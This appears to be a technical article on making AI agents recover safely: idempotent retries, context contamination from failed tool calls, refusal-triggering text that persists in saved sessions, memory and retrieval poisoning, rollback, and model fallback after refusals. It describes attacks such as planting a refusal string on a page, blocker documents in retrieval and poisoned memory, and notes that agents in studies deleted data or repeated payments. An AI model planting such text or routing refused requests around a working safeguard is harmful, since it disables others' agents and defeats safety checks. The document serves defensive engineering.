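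A key built from the exact arguments would have caught 96 of the 113 duplicated changes. Of the 17 it would have missed, 13 came from a task in which a model created the same address repeatedly under new names. But it would also have matched 250 changes that the tasks required, such as adding a product to a cart again after emptying it.

The key should therefore identify the intended action, not the wording of the request. Stripe suggests deriving it from an ID such as a shopping cart's. For the supplier's invoice, the harness could combine the task, the action and the invoice number, as in "task-82/pay/invoice-311". Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry.

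Before the first attempt, the harness should save the idempotency key and the original request outside the model's context, so they survive a crash or reset. If the model later requests the same payment with a different note, the harness can resend the saved request. A different amount or recipient needs more care. Stripe advises developers to confirm that the original payment didn't succeed and isn't still in progress before sending a corrected one with a new key.

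This design still works only if separate actions can be identified. If the company pays the invoice in two instalments, both payments would get the same key, and the service would block the second or return an error. The harness would need to number the instalments from an approved payment plan, because if it counted the model's requests, a repeated request for the same instalment would get a new number.

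Keys also do little to prevent other kinds of harm. In the ten harmful recoveries that weren't duplicates, agents deleted data or made a wrong change, such as ordering a product that wasn't part of the task. A key doesn't prevent a wrong order like this because there is no earlier request for it to match.

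## Should a failed attempt stay in the context of the next one?

A tool call can also fail because the model wrote it incorrectly. Suppose the support agent looks up a customer's account but enters an email address where the tool expects a customer number. The tool returns an error without changing anything, so retrying is safe. The error message that the harness adds to the history may help the model correct the call, but the history now also contains the wrong call, which the model could copy.

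Context contamination is a rise in an attempt's error rate caused by earlier failed attempts in its context. Two papers disagree about the remedy. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before a retry and calls this "always beneficial". Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared several ways of handling a failed call and found that clearing led to the most repetition.

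### A model of contaminated retries

Yang treats a task as a chain of T tool calls that must all succeed, with two error rates:

- **ε₀** is the chance that a step fails in the first attempt, when the context is clean.
- **ε₁** is the chance that a step fails in any later attempt, when the context contains a failed one. The model assumes that ε₁ is higher than ε₀.

The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ, and each later attempt with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. Small differences per step add up. In a task with ten steps, raising the error rate from 3% to 10% lowers an attempt's chance of success from 74% to 35%. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

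1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang assumes that if the harness clears the context, every attempt has the same chance of success as the first, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ. Clearing then always gives a higher chance of success, because p₀ is higher than p₁. This result follows from the assumptions and isn't a test of clearing.

Yang estimated the two error rates from results in Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent's coding agent solved 76.1% of the benchmark's 500 real software issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. Three independent attempts at the first attempt's success rate would solve 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% only if each later attempt has an 11.3% chance of success. If each attempt has eight steps, the error rate per step is 3.4% in a clean attempt (ε₀) and 23.9% in a contaminated one (ε₁), or 7.1 times as high. At these rates, a 99%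 chance of success would take 28 contaminated attempts but only four clean ones.

Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001. This is weak support for the model, because p₁ is set to reproduce the 81.2%. The ratio of 7.1 also depends on the assumed number of steps. It would be 3.7 with one step and 7.6 with 20.

The paper also gives a formula for the best number of steps per attempt for a fixed total, but a sign error in the proof makes it unreliable. With the fitted error rates and a budget of 100 steps, the formula gives about 28 steps per attempt, which leaves a 38% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. With ten-step attempts, the chance would be 84%.

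### Did the failed attempts cause the shortfall?

The estimate of ε₁ depends on the three attempts having shared a context. Verdent allowed "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't say whether they shared one. It compares the procedure to developers' "iterative trials and rollbacks", and a rollback could well remove the failed attempt from the context.

Differences in difficulty between issues could produce the same figures without any contamination. Suppose every attempt starts with a clean context, and the agent has a 93.7% chance per attempt of solving each of 406 of the 500 issues but can never solve the other 94.

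| Attempt | Issues left | Solved in this attempt | Solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | About 380 | 76.1% |
| Second | About 120 | About 24 | 80.9% |
| Third | About 96 | About 2 | 81.2% |

In this example, the later attempts do badly because most of the remaining issues are impossible for the agent. Clearing the context wouldn't help, since it is already clean. Yang's model predicts 78.8% after two attempts and this example predicts 80.9%, so the actual result could help distinguish the explanations, but Verdent doesn't report it.

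In Yang's own comparisons, two other agents had shortfalls about twice as large as the one at Verdent, and Yang attributes them to differences in task difficulty. USEagent, a coding agent, solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh starts, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. OpenHands solved 44.1% instead of the expected 79.0%.

The same pattern appears in the Toolathlon benchmark, for which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks in three independent runs. According to the counts in Lee (2026), *Capable but Unreliable*, about 24% of the runs succeeded. If every model-task pair had a 24% chance of success on each run, about 55% of pairs would succeed at least once in three runs, but only 35% did.

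A controlled experiment gives better evidence that contamination exists. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, on household tasks in a text simulation. They interrupted runs and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages. The model then continued from the same situation with the same number of moves left. The inserted failures lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9 points, so the failure content itself accounted for a further drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points.

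This effect is much smaller than a simple comparison of runs suggests. In the same simulation, runs without errors succeeded 40.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for runs in which errors made up at least 40% of the history. Hard tasks cause both errors and failure, so most of that gap may not come from the retained text. Wang and colleagues also report lower success after errors for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, but they didn't run the controlled experiment on those models.

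### Why do small models repeat a failed call?

Gumaan wanted to know which part of a failure record makes a model repeat the error. The experiments used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind most commercial agents. In a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, Gumaan introduced typical errors into correct calls, such as leaving out a required argument, then measured how likely each model was to write the wrong call before and after seeing it fail.

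The difference is the corrective gain:

corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the failure) − log P(failed call, after the failure)

A positive gain means that the failure record made the model less likely to repeat the failed call. The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.38, or about −1.03 per token, which means that the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8.

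Gumaan also used a measure that is easier to interpret, comparing the probabilities of four possible calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's average share rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 afterwards. The correct call also became more likely, because it has most of the same words as the failed one, but it gained much less.

To separate the effect of the call's wording from that of the error message, Gumaan also showed the models the call with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the harm. The error message slightly increased repetition in the office tasks and slightly reduced it when models repaired Python programs.

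So a better error message may not help models of this size much. Neither shortening the message nor adding a hint that named the right argument made a measurable difference. Repeating the failed call in the error message made things worse, because the call then appeared twice in the context. In the support case, a tool that replies "Invalid call:" followed by the full call would have this problem.

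### Four remedies

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. The standard harness kept the failed call and its error message. The main comparison was with four remedies:

- **Clear the attempt.** The harness deletes the failed call and its error message but keeps the earlier successful steps.
- **Forbid repetition in words.** The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a call that has failed.
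- **Describe the failure.** The harness replaces the call with a note such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted".
- **Block the string.** As the model writes, the harness rules out the final token that would complete an exact copy of the failed call. This requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which a harness that uses a provider's API usually lacks.

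| Harness | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 29% | 10 of 24 |
| Clear the attempt | 80% | 67% | 8 of 24 |
| Forbid repetition in words | 24% | 17% | 14 of 24 |
| Describe the failure | 16% | 8% | 8 of 24 |
| Block the string | 8% | 12% | 10 of 24 |

Clearing the failed attempt led to the most repetition because the model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The same context therefore always produces the same call. Deleting the failure restores the context that led to the wrong call, so the model makes that call again.

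Clearing a failed attempt from the context can work if the model samples randomly. Suppose a model gives the right call a 40% chance and a wrong call 60%. With greedy decoding, it writes the wrong call every time, however often the harness clears the context. If it samples from these probabilities, three clean attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success. Yang's formula for clean retries assumes this kind of variation. The formula also describes restarting the whole task, during which tool results may change, whereas Gumaan's harness deletes a single step.

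The results for the other remedies are less clear. Only blocking reduced repetition by a statistically reliable amount. Describing the failure fell just short of that, although the tests on all six models also favoured it. Forbidding repetition didn't reliably reduce it, but was the only remedy that reliably increased the number of solved tasks. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

Less repetition didn't lead to more success, partly because 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose when the harness expected a tool call. Blocking a repeated call could also lead the model to make a different useless one. In one case, the model repeated the same faulty file-writing command five times under the standard harness. When that exact command was blocked, the model kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

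These runs used a single model with half a billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about which remedy to choose for a large one. The negative gain was also closer to zero in larger models from the same family. A line through the six results reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan therefore rejects the 37.6 billion figure as a prediction and leaves open whether the largest models have the problem.

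### Errors that lead to more errors

Old mistakes can also lead to new ones that aren't exact copies. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To test the effect of past errors, they replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

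Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, became less accurate after a faulty history, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct one.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, didn't show this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in the context. Another possible reason they give is that the models didn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

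But a retry differs from the running-total task, where each turn is a new addition and the model can ignore most of its history. In a retry, the context contains a wrong solution to the same problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that wrong drafts made reasoning models more likely to make errors with a similar structure, even when the models were told that the drafts were wrong. Extra training and removing noise from the context both helped, but neither fully restored the performance the models had without a draft. The escape that Sinha and colleagues found may therefore not extend to an agent that retries a failed task.

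In the running-total task, a shorter history also reduced self-conditioning. This worked because the model needed only the latest total, whereas a support agent may need an account number from 30 steps earlier. Asking the model to check its own answers was less reliable. It helped some models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner and sometimes contained errors.

A harness that knows the correct value can give it to the model. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B numbered a long series of records with reasoning turned off. Partway through, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier answers. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the harness put the correct count before each new message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. A harness could do the same with facts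 it can check, such as the number of invoices an agent has processed.

### Restarting stronger models

Lee looked for a similar drift in the Toolathlon runs, among models that were at the frontier when the benchmark appeared. For each task, Lee identified the tools that most successful runs used. After a call to any other tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside this set than after a call within it. The text of the first call may have influenced the second, but this isn't clear evidence of contamination because the first call may also have put the agent in a worse position.

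Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual path were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow that path as closely as successful runs do, and the paper doesn't test it.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested early restarts of coding agents built on models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. A small monitoring model read the issue and the agent's last eight steps, then predicted whether the run would fail. If it predicted failure, the harness stopped the run and started again with a fresh context. In one version, the agent started from nothing. In the other, it could inspect the stopped run's code changes and choose whether to apply them, but it saw none of the earlier conversation.

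The table shows the share of issues solved when the researchers set the monitor to interrupt about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded.

| Model | No restart | Restart from nothing | Restart with the old changes on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 67.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Restarting from nothing helped a little, but clearing the conversation and offering the old changes to the next attempt helped more. The difference was largest for Qwen3.6-27B when the monitor was allowed to interrupt about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. In that setting, restarting from nothing solved 66.8% of the issues, barely more than not restarting, while restarting with the old changes on offer solved 71.8%.

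A restart can ruin a run that was going well. At the 25% setting, 27.5% of the otherwise successful runs that the monitor interrupted by mistake failed after a restart from nothing, compared with 8.8% when the agent could recover its changes. However, saving the changes increased token use by 20.5% to 43.8% across the three models and both settings, compared with 7.2% to 18.2% for a restart from nothing.

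Wang and colleagues chose not to give the agent a written summary because they had noticed that summaries tied the new attempt to the old one's faulty reasoning. But notes can also help. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on 82 engineering tasks. After a failed check, the agent learned which requirement it had missed and could submit again. The researchers compared three ways to proceed:

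- **Continue.** The agent kept its context and its files.
- **Restart with notes.** The harness restored the original files and gave the agent notes from earlier attempts.
- **Rewind.** The agent chose an earlier point in the run. The harness restored the context and files from that point and added a note about what the agent had learned since, such as ideas that had turned out to be wrong.

Agents that continued with the failed attempt in context stopped making progress earliest. Restarting with notes solved more tasks with both models, and rewinding solved the most. Both alternatives also undid changes to the files, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from removing the failed text. Rewinding can't undo effects outside the agent's working folder, such as a sent email.

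*Sentry* (2026) found that lessons about past failures lowered performance when they stayed in the context all the time. Its harness stores the lessons outside the context and shows the agent a few of them only while it is having the problem they address.

### A reset that kept a fault going

Removing old text can also make a large reasoning model repeat itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a bug in Claude Code that had this effect. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so that later calls include the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The prompt cache would have expired by then, so a shorter history would cost less to process.

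A bug made the harness repeat this clearing on every turn for the rest of the session, so each request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model could lose its reasoning about the current step too. The model kept working, but with less and less information about why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

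The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, because it kept changing the history. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company introduced the bug on March 26 and fixed it on April 10.

The fault resembles a metastable failure in the broad sense, though nothing was overloaded. The idle hour triggered it, and a setting that stayed on kept it going after the user returned. A retry couldn't have helped because the harness applied the same clearing to every new request.

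Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. This kind of bug would be easier to find if the harness recorded what each reset removes, because engineers could see in the log that an operation meant to run once was running on every turn.

### What should the next attempt see?

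Clearing the context helps when the next attempt can turn out differently and the agent doesn't need what the harness deletes. With Gumaan's small model, greedy decoding reproduced the same call. The bug in Claude Code deleted context the agent needed. The restarts with old code changes met both conditions, since the agent started with a fresh context but could still use its earlier work.

Gumaan proposes that the context should change after a failure, but not by adding the failed action itself. This rule fits most of these results. In the support case, the harness could remove the faulty call from the context, keep it in a separate log, and add a note saying "The account lookup failed because it needs a customer number, not an email address." If the model needs to see what it wrote, for instance to find a wrong digit in an account number, the note should include that number but not the whole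 call.

The note also has to list actions that succeeded, such as a refund, so that the model doesn't repeat them. If the ticket itself caused the failure, for example because its text triggers a refusal, removing the failed attempt won't help.

How strongly the evidence supports this approach depends on the model:

- **Very small models with greedy decoding.** Describing the failure or blocking the exact call is better supported than clearing alone, at least for reducing repetition.
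- **Coding models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.** A fresh context with the earlier code changes on offer worked better than a restart from nothing in all three models tested.
- **GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.** Going back to an earlier point with a short note worked better than continuing, but the benefit may come partly from restoring the files.
- **The strongest reasoning models of late 2026.** None of these studies isolates the effect of failed text on them, so neither a ratio of 7.1 nor an effect of zero is a safe assumption.

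A developer can measure the effect of keeping a failed attempt in a particular agent's context by saving the agent's state just after a real failure and continuing from there several times. Some runs would keep the failed call, some would replace it with a note, and the rest would delete it. Every run starts from the same task and files, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result.

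## How can one piece of text block every later run?

Removing a failed attempt from the context doesn't help when the failure came from something the agent read. If a safety classifier blocks the customer's log file in the support case, the file becomes poisoned state, meaning that any later call that contains it will probably get a refusal too, even in a run that starts days later.

### From one refusal to a blocked agent

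The failure can outlast its source in six steps:

1. **Read.** The agent opens the ticket, and the harness adds the log file to the session history.
2. **Refuse.** The next call includes the log file. The classifier blocks the call before the model writes anything.
3. **Store.** The harness saves the session so that it can resume later. A memory system that summarises each session may save part of the log file as well.
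4. **Retry.** The harness sends the same history again and gets another refusal.
5. **Clean.** An employee notices the problem and deletes the log file from the ticket.
6. **Resume.** The next run loads the saved session, which still contains the log file, and the classifier blocks it again.

After the fifth step, an engineer who opens the ticket will find nothing wrong with it, because the failure now comes only from the company's own copies.

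Conversely, if the company deletes only its own copies, the next run will open the ticket and fail. A reset therefore works only if it meets both parts of this recovery condition:

- The reset reaches every place where the text is stored and from which later runs load it.
- The agent doesn't read the text again.

The table applies the condition to a log file that is in the session history, the agent's notes and the ticket.

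| What the company does | Where the log file remains | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Retries the call | Session, notes, ticket | Refusal at once |
| Starts a new session | Notes, ticket | Refusal when the harness loads the notes |
| Deletes the session and the notes | Ticket | Refusal after the agent opens the ticket |
| Cleans only the ticket | Session, notes | Refusal at once |
| Cleans all three | Nowhere | The agent can continue |

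The more copies of the text there are, the more likely a clean-up is to miss one. If there are four copies and each has an independent 90% chance of being removed, the chance of removing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### Anthropic's refusal test string

The best-documented example involves a fixed string in Anthropic's documentation that reliably triggered a refusal. Starting with the Claude 4 models, a classifier could stop an answer partway through without a message explaining why. Developers could use the string to test how their programs handled this, instead of writing a request that broke Anthropic's rules.

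The string worked in any text that reached the model, including tickets, web pages and tool results. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that the resulting refusals could be "sticky". If a program stored the conversation and replayed it, one copy of the string could block all future requests until somebody removed it. Frichette considered this a risk in programs that put untrusted text into prompts without safeguards, not a vulnerability in Claude itself.

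Some people used the string to keep Claude away. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr described adding it to every page of a personal blog in response to spam from language models. Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work because Claude often read cached copies of pages. Similarly, after a site owner removes harmful text from a page, agents might still receive the old version from a cache that neither the owner nor the agent's operator controls.

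The string could also stop a security check. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gave the example of an automated system that reviews source code or design documents. If a document contained the string, the model would stop before the system ran its checks, and the record could look like a normal completion. Olejnik recommended marking such a document "assessment incomplete" and keeping the state of each review separate, so that one refusal couldn't suppress a whole batch.

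### The Wikipedia talk page

In March 2026, an AI agent built on Claude was editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist. Someone posted the string on the account's talk page, where other editors could leave messages. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's blog, reports that a scheduled program ran the agent and that each session ended when the agent fetched the page.

According to the post, finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging. The sessions ended without an error message, so they looked the same as sessions stopped by a timeout, a rate limit or a bug. The first clue was a series of usage policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. The first attempted fix was therefore to remove the agent's Wikipedia task, but the failures continued.

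The recovery condition suggests why. Without the Wikipedia task, the agent had no reason to fetch the talk page again, but earlier runs had already contaminated the saved context. The operator eventually changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the contaminated context.

The agent also submitted a filter to its harness's public code, to replace the string in web fetch and search results. This filter alone wouldn't have repaired the agent, because it checks only new results and the string was already in the history. A filter that checked each complete request would cover both new results and the history.

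Other sources confirm parts of this account. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* covers the ban and the blog. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the string silenced the agent the first time but had no effect when an editor posted it again about a week later. An editor then checked the public code and found that the operator had changed it in between. TomWikiAssist (2026) also wrote in *The Interrogation* that the string no longer affected its responses.

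The agent's blog is the only source for the twelve hours, the wrong first diagnosis and the contaminated context, and it isn't neutral. The Wikipedian notes that the blog left out a conduct complaint the agent had filed against human editors, and some editors wondered whether the account was really an autonomous agent. But the technical account is plausible because it matches what Frichette and Aphyr reported about the string.

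### The problem without the string

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer triggered a refusal. Ordinary text can still trigger one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the safety checks on these models cover everything the model reads, including memory, web search results, files and content from connectors, which link Claude to other services, so content that the user didn't type can also cause a block.

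According to the same page, Claude's apps can switch a conversation to another model after a block. If the user switches back, the original model's safeguards may block the conversation again because the original request is still part of it. Anthropic says editing the earlier message often helps.

Users described a similar problem in April 2026, when Anthropic was introducing new protections against cyber misuse. PiunikaWeb reported that security researchers couldn't resume some Claude Code sessions. If earlier context had triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up message could be rejected, and the researchers had to restart the session. At least one user also found that agents failed when they encountered security-related content in a codebase. These are individual complaints, some about sessions for developing exploits, so they don't show how often the safeguards blocked harmless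 work.

Ordinary text that triggers a refusal is harder to remove than the test string. A harness could search for the string and replace it, but a classifier may react to the meaning of a passage or to several passages together. For example, the customer's log file and a note about the attacker's methods might each be acceptable alone but cause a refusal together, so removing either one might be enough. But deleting the log file may not help if a summary still describes the attack in different words. The recovery condition therefore has to cover any version of the text that causes the same refusal, as well as exact copies.

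### Refusals from retrieved documents

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the context before the model answers. A document that causes refusals can then affect every user whose question retrieves it, even though each user starts with a clean session.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, tested whether an attacker could cause this deliberately. They added texts designed to set off a model's safety training to three large document collections, then asked eight models questions that they could normally answer. With one added text per question, the share of questions that the models refused or failed to answer depended strongly on the collection:

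| Question set | Lowest share among the eight models | Highest share | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65% | 97% | 79% |
| Natural Questions | 32% without GPT-4, 25% with it | 69% | 25% |
| MS-MARCO | 26% without GPT-4, 25% with it | 65% | 25% |

An attacker who knew how the search system worked needed fewer texts. On HotpotQA, 785 texts in a collection of 5.2 million blocked about 3,900 of 4,232 questions for GPT-3.5, or about five questions per text.

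Some obvious defences failed. Rewriting the user's question raised the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 95% to 97%, removing duplicate documents changed nothing, and retrieving more documents per question made the attack more successful. A check for unnatural wording was better at detecting the added texts, though Suo and colleagues thought a more careful attacker might evade it.

These models are much older than those of late 2026, so the percentages don't show how vulnerable current agents are. The refusals also came from the models, not from separate classifiers. But research on such attacks has continued. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) cites work in which a single "blocker" document made a retrieval system refuse to answer. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) builds on the idea that a method that causes refusals on one kind of question often works on similar ones.

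A blocked document causes the same problem for a harness as the ticket in the support case. Retrying the same question, even in a new session, will usually retrieve the same document. The company has to remove the document from the collection or exclude it from the search results.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that text in a single document can also overload a guardrail (a model that checks an agent's actions) shared by several agents. Operators must then choose between failing open, which lets unchecked actions through, and failing closed, which also stops legitimate work.

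### How long does poisoned memory last?

The best evidence on how long unwanted text survives in an agent's memory, and how often later runs load it, comes from attacks that steer the agent rather than block it.

Attackers can often get the text into memory easily. In *Hidden in Memory*, they succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening the history, summarising it or ranking memories by relevance didn't reliably remove malicious instructions already in memory.

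*MemoryDojo* added an attack to one tool result in the first session of a series, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. It compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. With a simple attack text, later sessions retrieved at least part of it 33% to 90% of the time, depending on the memory system.

In longer series of up to 60 sessions, the attack text usually came back less often as time passed. The exception was Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the context and still supplied the text over half the time more than 30 sessions later. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, retrieval in Letta fell from 56% to 8%, and rates across all five systems ranged from 5% to 44%. An agent with a long history may therefore be less exposed to new bad text than one with an empty memory.

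The text also spread to new entries. The benchmark keeps retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so old entries aren't copied directly into new ones. But if the agent acts on the attack text, its actions and answers can put the same content into the new record. When the researchers optimised the attack text for each memory system, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that brought back the attack included an entry from a later session. In up to 18%, only later entries came back, so deleting the original entry wouldn't have prevented those retrievals.

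### Can an agent roll it back?

The simplest rollback restores a copy of the memory from before the bad text arrived, but this also deletes everything useful the agent has saved since. If the support agent stored the log file 30 sessions ago, the company would lose 30 sessions of notes on its customers. Deleting only the bad entries avoids that loss, but the company first has to find them and everything derived from them.

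In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the memory system include it in a summary and then deleted only the original record. Qwen2.5-7B still revealed the code in about two thirds of cases when asked directly. Agents that had never seen the code never produced it. In another test, the complete code was gone, but its parts survived in separate records, along with a rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

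When the researchers deleted or rebuilt every summary that had used the original record, the models no longer recovered the code. This directly supports the first part of the recovery condition, although the experiment involved secrets, not refusals. The method also required a complete record of which summaries came from which source, which many real memory systems don't keep when they rewrite and merge entries. A filter that blocked new copies of the exact code was less useful because it couldn't remove what was already in memory.

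Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested whether agents could clean up their own memory. They ran 310 cases with each of 24 combinations of harness, model and memory system. Bad content persisted in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then gave the agents a general clean-up prompt that didn't identify the bad content, with these average results:

- **Removed the bad content:** 86.3% of the poisoned cases.
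- **Kept every good memory that the test required:** 62.5%.
- **Did both:** 56.1%.

The agents usually removed the bad content but often damaged good memories too. The harness made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 and the same memory system, A-MEM, agents did both in 93% of cases under the OpenClaw harness but in only 24% under Hermes. A memory system that is easy to repair in one agent may therefore be hard to repair in another.

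Clean-up works better when the harness knows which memory entry is bad. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the known bad entry and searching the memory again restored normal behaviour in more than 90% of the cases analysed. If nobody knows which entry is bad, its origin may be a better guide than its wording. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 bad entries, giving each a combined score from zero to one for removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the entries were false statements that sounded plausible. The paper tested its own format for recording origins, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

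Origin records would help in the support case, because the harness could find every note that came from the ticket without knowing which line had caused the refusal. But the records have to stay attached to the text each time it is summarized. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should count as complete only when it has repaired every affected entry discovered, not just the first one reported.

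*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 included any way to roll back. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it took. The results from *MemSecBench* and *memorywire* provide some of these missing measurements. Ding and colleagues also warn that a rollback can itself do harm, as when the agent in the earlier example returned to a checkpoint and repeated its bank transfer.

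Clean-up is easier to verify after a refusal than after an attack that steers the agent. If the call succeeds once the harness has removed the suspected text, the remaining context no longer causes the refusal. An agent that still follows a false memory may show no sign of it.

### Is this a metastable failure?

Stored text that causes refusals fits the broad definition of a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop maintains a bad state after the trigger has gone. If two copies of the support agent receive the same harmless tickets, but only one has the log file in its notes, that copy gets refusals for as long as the file stays there, while the other answers the tickets. The original ticket was the trigger, and the harness sustains the loop by loading the notes for each run and keeping them for the next.

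But this definition covers a great deal. A damaged settings file that crashes a program at every start would also qualify. The analogy is useful mainly because it explains why repairing the original source may not end the failure. It is misleading if it suggests that the same remedies will work:

| | Overload that retries sustain | Stored text that causes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| What remains after the trigger | A queue of requests and retries | A copy of the text |
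| Load during the failure | Above normal | Often below normal |
| Effect of an hour without traffic | The queue empties and service recovers | None |
| Effect of more servers | May end the failure | None |
| Remedy | Reduce the load | Remove every copy and avoid reading the text again |

A refusal often lowers the load because it can end a task early. If a ticket normally takes 30 calls and the classifier blocks the fourth, the blocked run makes 26 fewer calls. A scheduled agent that fails once an hour, without retries, can therefore stay blocked for months without overloading anything. This case doesn't meet the strict definition, which requires an overload that sustains itself by creating extra work.

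Retries from a blocked session can make healthy sessions fail too. Suppose a company is limited to 100 model calls a minute and its healthy sessions need 70. If a blocked session retries 40 times a minute, the total rises to 110 and the rate limit causes some of the healthy sessions' calls to fail. If the harness resends only those calls, and rejected calls don't count towards the limit, the healthy sessions recover soon after someone stops the blocked one. But if the harness restarts each failed task from the beginning, the healthy sessions could need more than 100 calls a minute, and the overload could continue even after the blocked session ends.

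Failed runs could also write more bad state. Let n be the average number of later runs that load a bad entry before someone deletes it, and p the chance that each of those runs saves another bad entry. Each entry then leads to this many new ones on average:

R = n × p

If 20 runs load a bad entry and each has a 10% chance of saving another, R is 2, and the number of bad entries doubles with each generation. If the chance is only 2%, R is 0.4, and a single bad entry leads to fewer than one more in total, on average. When R is above 1, more and more runs fail. If the harness retries or restarts them, the extra work can also cause an overload in the strict sense.

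*MemoryDojo* shows that text that steers an agent can create new entries, but R may be much lower for text that causes refusals. When a classifier blocks a call before any output, the model can't save a note about it. New copies then have to come from the software around the model, such as a memory system that processes the failed session or a harness that quotes the blocked text in an error report another agent later reads.

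## Should a refused request go to another model?

An agent sometimes needs the text that causes a refusal. In the support case, the customer needs help after a break-in, and the log file is the evidence. Deleting it would end the refusals, but the agent could no longer investigate. A fallback keeps the log file in the context and sends the request to another model, which may answer it. Anthropic recommends this for many refusals but not all. A harness that sends every refused request to another model can bypass a safeguard that was working correctly.

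### How Anthropic's fallback works

Anthropic added a "fallbacks" setting to its API on June 9, 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5. Since July 24, developers have been able to set it to "default" and let Anthropic choose the second model. Suppose the support agent runs on Claude Fable 5.1 with this setting:

1. **A classifier declines.** The safety classifier stops the call that contains the log file and gives the refusal the category "cyber".
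2. **The API chooses a model.** It runs the same request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. If Anthropic recommends none, the refusal stands.
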